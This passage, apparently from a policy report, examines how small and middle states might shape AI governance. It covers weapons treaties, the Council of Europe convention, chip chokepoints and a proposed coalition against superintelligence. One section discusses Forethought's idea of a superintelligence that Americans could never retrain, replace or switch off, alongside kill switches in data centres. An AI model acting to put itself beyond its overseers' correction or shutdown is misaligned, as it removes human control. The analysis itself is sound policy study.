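Support is well past Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of one third of states. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, and wider counts reach about 130. Both figures are well below the 163 states that voted for the latest resolution, which did not specify a binding instrument. Bot Mutiny lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. All six have substantial arms industries, and the first three are the kind of ally whose signatures made the landmine treaty credible.

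Austria and its partners could now follow the Ottawa method and negotiate elsewhere. They could also use the General Assembly, where states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017 by 122 votes to one, after a campaign that Austria also helped lead. More than 70 states have joined the treaty, but none of them has nuclear weapons, and no nuclear power has given up weapons because of it.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably do better than that, since many more countries make or buy drones than nuclear weapons, and some drone makers could be persuaded to join. It would do little to restrain Russia in Ukraine. The choice is between binding rules that leave out the most important military powers and two more years of talks that any of those powers can stop. The talks do not prevent a separate treaty, so supporters could start drafting one now and keep attending in Geneva.

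### A softer approach to military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea, both middle powers, have tried asking for less. In 2023 they began a series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, which cover uses from logistics to targeting and produce voluntary principles. The first text warned that AI "will drastically impact the future of military operations" (quoted in Natorski 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

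| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries present | No | No |

Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine were among the countries that endorsed the 2026 text. The text contained 20 principles, including that humans remain responsible for AI weapons, that commanders have clear lines of control, and that states test systems thoroughly. Delegates told reporters that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some governments reluctant to sign anything.

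REAIM lost the support of both great powers within three years, even though a voluntary text should be easier to accept than a treaty. This weakens the argument that Austria failed in Geneva because it asked for too much. The summits have been more successful at keeping states talking. According to a United Nations transcript, the Netherlands had 63 co-sponsors for a 2025 resolution that proposed three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026.

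### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who later accepted the role of summit host in New Delhi, chaired the final negotiations. The EU and 11 non-member countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, also took part. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024.

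Its parties must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life. More specifically, they have to:

- assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to those values
- keep records that let affected people challenge a decision, and give them a way to complain
- tell people, where appropriate, that they are dealing with a machine
- consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban

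These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state can either apply the same duties or address the risks through other measures it chooses, a compromise that the United States wanted. The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. Research and development are also exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. Training a frontier model would therefore mostly fall outside the treaty.

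The United States, Britain, the EU, Norway and Israel were among the first ten signatories. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine signed in the first half of 2025. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by members of the Council. A year after it opened for signature, nobody had ratified it. The Swiss government decided in February 2025 to ratify it and planned to have a draft of the necessary law ready by the end of 2026.

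Schneider's committee got the United States to sign a binding text on AI, which Austria has not managed. The exemptions were a large part of what the committee conceded in return. China did not take part.

### Could the method work for frontier AI?

Norms can influence companies in countries that reject a treaty, as Textron's decision suggests. Something similar happened at Google in 2018, when thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The promise stayed in its published principles for about seven years, which is a long time in AI. Google removed it in February 2025, when competition and the political mood had changed and breaking with the norm had become profitable.

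A campaign can also influence a great power through its allies. Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty may not help anyone use mines, so American planners could not count on most NATO armies for such help. Campaigns also produce definitions that others can use later, just as they can use the Finnish manuals on detecting chemical weapons. The September text from Geneva will be useful to anyone who drafts a treaty on autonomous weapons, in whatever forum.

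The main difficulty is that advanced AI depends on very few states. Each of the 40 or so countries that stopped producing landmines made the weapon scarcer. But about four-fifths of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China, so even if a hundred other countries promised never to train a frontier model, they might not prevent a single large training run.

Frontier AI is also much more useful than landmines. Armies had other ways to defend a border, and most civilians had no use for mines. The same AI model that could help attack a computer network also writes software and answers medical questions for millions of people. Five countries withdrew from the ban on mines when they felt threatened, so a government that believed its economy or security depended on AI would be unlikely to accept a ban on it for long.

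Stigma also works only if people can recognise violations. A photograph of a freshly laid mine is good evidence, so volunteers could monitor the mine ban treaty without inspectors. Violations are harder to recognise with autonomous weapons, because the wreckage of a drone may not show whether a person approved the strike. Similarly, a photograph of a data centre would not show whether a forbidden AI training run had taken place there.

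Several groups have nevertheless tried to draw a line for frontier AI:

- In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, agreed on a list of red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.
- In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations issued a Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026 but offered only examples of what they might be.
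- In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed it.
- MIRI's draft treaty has the most exact limit, a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but no government behind it.

None of these lists or limits began as a government's proposal. Some would forbid an ability, others a kind of system, and others an amount of computation. Landmine campaigners could state their aim as "ban landmines", while "no training above 10²⁴ FLOP" needs an explanation.

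Limits on particular uses of AI are the easiest to campaign for. The United States and China have already said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and most people can understand that rule without technical knowledge. Austria or another small state could ask the General Assembly to extend the promise to every nuclear power. This would not limit the training of frontier models, but it would start from a rule that both the United States and China have accepted.

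## How much bargaining power small states have

Austria has won more than 160 votes at the UN for its resolutions on autonomous weapons, but Russia and the United States kept a mandate for treaty talks out of the Geneva decision. A small state needs leverage to get a great power to accept a limit it dislikes. People who write about advanced AI have suggested that this leverage could come from a product that AI companies can't do without, a coalition large enough to threaten the great powers, or the right to set rules for a domestic market.

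### What Keohane thought small states could do

The American political scientist Robert Keohane gave the classic account of the problem in *Lilliputians' Dilemmas* (1969). He sorted states by what they can do to the international system, as their own leaders see it, and ignored population. Willis (2021), in *Breaking the paradigm(s)*, a review of research on small states, lists his four classes:

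- **System-determining** states shape the system by themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.
- **System-influencing** states cannot dominate it but can still change it, alone or with others.
- **System-affecting** states achieve little alone but may have an effect in a small group or through an international institution. Youde (2014), in *Stuck in the Middle with Who?*, quotes this as Keohane's definition of a middle power.
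- **System-ineffectual** states have an effect only in groups so large that no single member counts for much. These are the small powers, and they mostly have to adjust to what others decide.

A country can move between these classes. Austria has one vote among 193 in the General Assembly, but it acted as a middle power when it wrote the first draft of the landmine treaty for a group of willing governments.

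Later scholars have found Keohane's bottom class too pessimistic. Pacific island leaders told Theys (*Small States Reconsidered*, 2022) that they regard their countries as large ocean states, and their control of huge areas of sea has given them a real voice on climate and the oceans. *It's Not the Size, It's the Relationship* (Long, 2017) argues for dropping the category of small state altogether, because a country can be very weak militarily in a relationship but much less weak economically. On this view, a state's bargaining power over AI depends on what it has that Washington, Beijing or a developer needs.

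According to Willis, Keohane argued in 1971 that the United States often gave way to small allies on matters they cared about because it was so preoccupied with communism. The allies could be stubborn about a few interests because nothing they did would upset the international order. Their leverage came from the rivalry between the great powers. A neutral state has less leverage of this kind because it has no alliance to threaten to leave.

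Long's *Small States, Great Power?* divides the power of small states by its source: an asset of their own, a coalition, or a relationship with a great power. Any of these can enable a state to compel another government to do something it would rather not do, or can simply make the state useful because it offers something the other government wants but could manage without. A state that is only useful often gets the favours it asks for, but it cannot insist on them.

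### Machines that few others make

Very few companies supply some of the steps in making an AI chip. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures this with an index that adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares in per cent. Three equal suppliers would score about 3,300, and a single supplier scores

100² = 10,000.

Chip-design software scores 2,030, and the fast memory next to an AI chip scores 4,174. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, score 10,000 because only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Austria and Switzerland also have companies with strong positions in chip-making.

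| Company | Product | Market position | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, Netherlands | EUV machines | 100% | Public shareholders, including large American funds |
| IMS Nanofabrication, Austria | Multi-beam mask writers, which draw the master pattern that a printing machine copies | Leader, with NuFlare of Japan as its main rival | Intel kept a majority in 2023 after selling about 20% to Bain Capital and 10% to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC |
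| VAT, Switzerland | Vacuum valves for chip-making machines | About three-quarters, by the company's figures | Public shareholders |

The best-known example is the Netherlands, which has about 18 million people, too many to count as a small state by the usual limit. Of the three governments, only the Dutch one has faced a long and public test of how much bargaining power such a position gives.

#### How Washington shaped the Dutch licences

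In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship an EUV machine to China. US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo pressed the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to block the shipment. When Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, officials gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The licence had just expired, and the Dutch government did not renew it. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

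The next dispute was about an older generation of machines, which China was still buying in large numbers. In October 2022 the United States barred its companies from selling China much of the equipment for making advanced chips, and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. They agreed in January 2023. From 1 September that year, ASML needed a Dutch licence to export the more advanced of these older machines.

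That October, the US government went further and claimed authority over two even older ASML models because they contained American parts. At the end of the year, the Dutch government partly revoked a licence that still allowed ASML to ship machines to China. In September 2024, the Dutch government brought the two older models under its own licensing system, so it now formally decides on exports that the US had already restricted.

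The United States could insist because ASML depends on it too. The light source for ASML's EUV machines comes from a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that American export rules also reach some chip-making equipment built abroad with American technology.

It was mainly the United States that used the chokepoint in this case, although the Netherlands formally imposed the export controls. The Dutch had security concerns of their own and influenced the scope and timing of the controls. China still accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, which would not have happened if the United States had got everything it wanted. But there is no public sign that a Dutch government has ever used ASML to win a concession on how American companies develop AI.

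#### Could anyone pull the lever?

If the Netherlands stopped ASML from selling EUV machines until the United States accepted limits on AI training, factories in Taiwan would go on making Nvidia's chips with the machines they already have, so the effect on AI would be slow. Withdrawing ASML's maintenance engineers would hurt sooner. But ASML would lose its main customers at once, and Washington could cut off the light sources the machines need. Leicht grants in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that countries with large positions in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but calls using it "economically suicidal".

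Austria and Switzerland have less bargaining power. The Austrian government could refuse an export licence for a mask writer, but Intel, which is based in California, controls the company that makes them, and the US government has owned about a tenth of Intel since August 2025. Chipmakers would also keep the mask writers they already have. The Swiss valve maker VAT has no foreign parent, but it makes many of its valves in Malaysia, and its customers include the big American toolmakers Applied Materials and Lam Research. A Swiss embargo could cause delays because these customers would need time to approve another supplier's valves, but it would also give them a strong reason not to depend on a Swiss supplier again.

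China can retaliate as well. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of key decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in Nijmegen. Within days China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant, and carmakers in several countries began to run short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. The Netherlands, with 18 million people, struggled to keep up such pressure for two months, so a country of nine million should not count on doing better.

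Brookings advises Europe, Japan and South Korea against using their positions to apply pressure, because this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It suggests they instead make their mutual dependence with the United States more visible, so that everyone has a reason for restraint. This is a sensible use of a chokepoint, but it only protects a state from being cut off and does not give it a say over anyone else's AI models.

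### A coalition to stop superintelligence

Keohane suggested that states too weak to have influence alone should form a group. Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, have drafted the most ambitious plan of this kind for AI. Middle powers would sign a binding agreement to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. They could begin without the consent of either great power.

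The agreement would work through escalating pressure:

1. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and restrict imports of AI services from them.
2. They agree on red lines for dangerous research and attach a penalty to each. The penalties run from tighter export controls through sanctions to complete economic isolation.
3. When a country crosses a red line, every member applies the penalty at the same time, so that retaliation falls on the whole group and not on one government.
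4. In extreme cases, members may treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.
5. A country escapes the penalties by joining a system of verification, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty.

The commitments would take effect only once the signatories represented at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its people. The drafters hope that each great power would then see a chance to isolate the other by joining first. They also warn that time is short, because a government that thought it was close to superintelligence might accept enormous temporary losses for total victory.

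The EU and India together would just pass both thresholds, with roughly 21% of output and 23% of people. Switzerland, Singapore, Austria, Norway and Finland together have about 2.5% of output and less than 0.5% of people. They could join, and Austria and Finland would already count as part of the EU, but the coalition would not depend on them. Their position closely matches Keohane's description of a small power in a large group.

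#### Leicht's objections and some replies

Leicht praises the plan for being honest about what it would take, but thinks those requirements show it can't work. He makes three objections.

If the group stopped supplying American chip factories, any member could gain a great deal by quietly resuming sales. It would win the orders and the US government's goodwill, while the others bore the losses from the embargo. The plan also has no exit provisions, so a government that changed its mind halfway could not easily withdraw. And the members would have different views of the United States, China and the danger from advanced AI.

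The draft partly addresses the first objection. Because nothing takes effect below the threshold and all members apply penalties together, no member has to face the United States alone at the start. This makes it easier to join but doesn't reduce the reward for leaving. The second objection is harder to meet, because a threat of automatic penalties is credible only if members can't easily back out, and adding an exit would weaken it.

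In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, makes the more basic argument that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A government that believed this would see nothing to gain by defecting. Leicht anticipates the argument and replies that even if it is true, nobody has got very far in persuading smaller governments of it. That may change, but for now the objection about defection still applies to any government worried mainly about its economy.

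Researchers at MIRI defend partial coalitions on different grounds. They argue that an agreement against superintelligence can succeed without every country if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. A coalition of middle powers could include Taiwan and South Korea, which have chip factories, and the Netherlands, where ASML builds chipmaking machines. But one American company supplies about 86% of AI chips, and most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. MIRI's condition is therefore much easier to meet with the United States as a member than as an opponent.

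### Plans that ask for less

In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers should concentrate on adopting AI well in their governments and economies, because they can compete and even lead in this race. In an earlier essay, Leicht suggested how to turn that into influence. As AI makes intelligence cheap, other things become scarce, such as factories, robots and industrial data. A country that is strong in one of these can trade it for access to AI models and protection, and should do so early, because the terms will get worse.

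Leicht also thinks criminals and terrorists may first use AI to cause serious harm in rich countries with unprepared governments, so spending on defences against cyberattacks or engineered diseases would protect those countries' citizens and reduce the wider risk. A small state could build these defences without anyone's permission. This would not affect AI developers' decisions, but Leicht believes outsiders could not change them anyway.

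Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought has a bolder plan for liberal democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. As in Keohane's 1971 essay, the idea is that allies can set conditions for their help because the United States needs them, in this case to beat China.

In the first stage, they would support the United States with chips, data centres and diplomacy, and demand guaranteed access to the best AI in return. To make the demand credible, they would have to be willing to turn to China if the United States refused. Later they might insist on "kill switches" in American data centres. In the second stage, they would use their remaining leverage to have superintelligence built so that it refuses to help the United States or China crush other countries.

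Davidson acknowledges that the second stage would bind the United States only if Americans could never retrain, replace or switch off the AI, which they might well consider insane. Checking such a promise would be more like predicting who would win a civil war than inspecting a training run.

Singapore's experience suggests that the first stage has problems too. Davidson suggests investing in AI companies as one way to secure access, and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, co-led a $30 billion investment round in Anthropic in February 2026. Singaporeans still lost access when Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos model that June. Brookings explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until the controls were lifted.

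Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four strategies. A state can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one great power, share resources with other countries, or hedge by combining suppliers. Some of these strategies suit a state of five to ten million people much better than others.

| Strategy | What it takes | For a state of five to ten million |
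|---|---|---|
| Adopt AI well (Leicht and Ball) | Capable companies and public services | Open to all five states examined here |
| Specialise (Chatham House) | A product that is hard to replace, and the means to keep it from foreign buyers | Open to a few; Intel already controls Austria's best candidate |
| Align (Chatham House) | Money, energy, land or a security tie | Natural for Norway and Finland; costly for a neutral state's reputation |
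| Share (Chatham House) | Partners who trust one another | Open, for example through the EU or a Nordic group building data centres |
| Hedge (Chatham House) | Engineers who can combine rival systems, and no urgent military threat | Open to Singapore and probably Switzerland |
| Trade help for guarantees (Davidson) | Something the United States badly needs, and a believable option of turning to China | Mostly closed to one small state alone |
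| Deter jointly (Conjecture and ControlAI) | Large markets and readiness for an embargo | Open to join, not to lead |

Hedging suits neutral and non-aligned states best, but it may be getting harder. Brookings describes a draft letter from the US State Department, which Reuters reported in August 2026. In it, the department tells recipients that membership in Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, is a commitment they cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The likely target was a new Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation, but the wording could also cover a project among middle powers unconnected to China. It is unclear whether Washington ever sent the letter, a question that matters more to Singapore than to most states because it is a member of Pax Silica.

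### Rules for a small market

States can also regulate the AI models that companies sell on their territory. By 30 July 2026, Schwab and colleagues had examined what their twenty middle-power jurisdictions had adopted for general-purpose AI. They looked for provisions on assessing risks to society, evaluating models, banning dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

Sixteen of the twenty had provisions on at least three of these subjects, and eleven covered all four, although only five of those eleven had more than one provision on each. The rules were weak in their legal force and in whom they bound. Only a low share of the provisions were binding, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Most of the careful definitions were in strategies and guidance, which are not binding.

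Most duties fell on companies that use AI, public bodies that buy it, or platforms that distribute it. Bans covered how people use a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so authorities usually have to wait until someone misuses it. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on their findings. Schwab and colleagues left out defence and national security, where many rules are secret, so these results cover only civilian law.

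A small country can fix some of this at home, for example by letting its evaluators order a remedy or by requiring companies to report near misses. Changing how a developer in California trains a model is much harder. Officials often hope for a "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt the EU's rules everywhere because running two systems would cost too much. This worked fairly well for data protection, but Schwab and colleagues cite a dispute over whether it works for AI. A developer can cheaply sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents only for Europe. But the EU's code of practice asks for safety measures in the model itself, and a separate model for each market would be very expensive.

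Developers can also withhold their models from a country whose rules they dislike. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer the EU its next model that could handle images, because it found the EU's rules unpredictable. Skipping Switzerland, which produces a little under 1% of the world's output, would cost a developer far less than skipping the EU, and Swiss companies would lose access to the model. A small state that wants binding rules for developers will probably do better to copy the EU's, since a company that already meets them has no reason to leave.

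Leicht doubts that even the EU could enforce a rule that seriously burdened an American developer, because the developer would ask Washington for help. He thinks foreign regulation of technology worked best when few politicians were paying attention, and that this is no longer the case. Canada's experience supports him. In June 2025 Donald Trump broke off trade talks over a Canadian tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later.

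### The tariffs on Switzerland

Being rich and neutral gave Switzerland little protection against such pressure in 2025. On 2 April Trump announced a tariff of 31% on Swiss goods, compared with 20% for the EU. A week later he temporarily cut the Swiss rate to 10% while governments negotiated. Swiss officials believed they had a deal, but on 31 July Trump set the rate at 39%, one of the highest for any country, effective 7 August. The EU had just agreed to a rate of 15%.

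Trump objected to the American trade deficit with Switzerland, about $38 billion in goods in 2024. The Swiss president, Karin Keller-Sutter, flew to Washington two days before the tariff took effect and met the secretary of state, but not Trump. Switzerland did not retaliate. It had abolished its own tariffs on industrial goods at the start of 2024, so it could no longer offer to cut them, which would have been its most obvious concession. The United States was buying nearly a fifth of Swiss exports.

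The breakthrough came through business. On 4 November executives from Rolex, the investment firm Partners Group and other Swiss companies visited Trump at the White House, bringing a gold desk clock and an engraved gold bar. Ten days later the two governments announced that the tariff would fall to 15%. The price was considerable:

- Swiss companies would invest $200 billion in the United States by the end of 2028. That is about a fifth of Switzerland's yearly output, though Roche and Novartis had already announced $73 billion of investment there in April.
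- Switzerland would admit fixed amounts of American meat free of duty each year: 500 tonnes of beef, 1,000 of bison and 1,500 of poultry. It would also cut tariffs on fish and some other farm products.
- The two sides would work more closely on export controls and the screening of foreign investment, and Switzerland would stay away from taxes on digital services.

None of this was about AI, and tariffs are a poor guide to how Washington would react to a Swiss rule on model evaluation. But the last item shows how easily a trade dispute can spread to technology policy. If the Swiss government wanted to regulate American AI developers, it would have to consider how much another tariff would cost Swiss watchmakers and machine builders.

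During the negotiations, no Swiss official publicly threatened to withhold VAT's valves, though the American chip industry depends on them. Swiss executives offered Trump the money and factories he wanted, and Switzerland got the same tariff rate as the EU, whose economy is about twenty times as large. No foreign government could block these tariffs, but in February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the law behind them did not authorise them, and the administration turned to other laws.

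This is good evidence that small states are useful, but almost no evidence that they can compel others. The other cases are similar. The Netherlands gained some flexibility on the details of export controls that it could not refuse, and the UAE got its chips by accepting American terms. The coalition that would compel the great powers has only been proposed, and it would need members far larger than Switzerland or Singapore. The EU may be able to use its market to compel a developer, but a small member state has only a share in that decision.

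Small states still gain some bargaining power from being useful. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, middle powers do best where governments need coordination rather than coercion, for instance in keeping channels open when tensions rise. But being useful is only enough to win small concessions. Washington and Beijing might let a Swiss working group draft a form for reporting AI incidents, because they would give up little and avoid an argument. Letting foreign inspectors into their data centres would be a much larger concession, and a small state has nothing to offer that is worth that much to them. They would agree to inspections only if each wanted to inspect the other.
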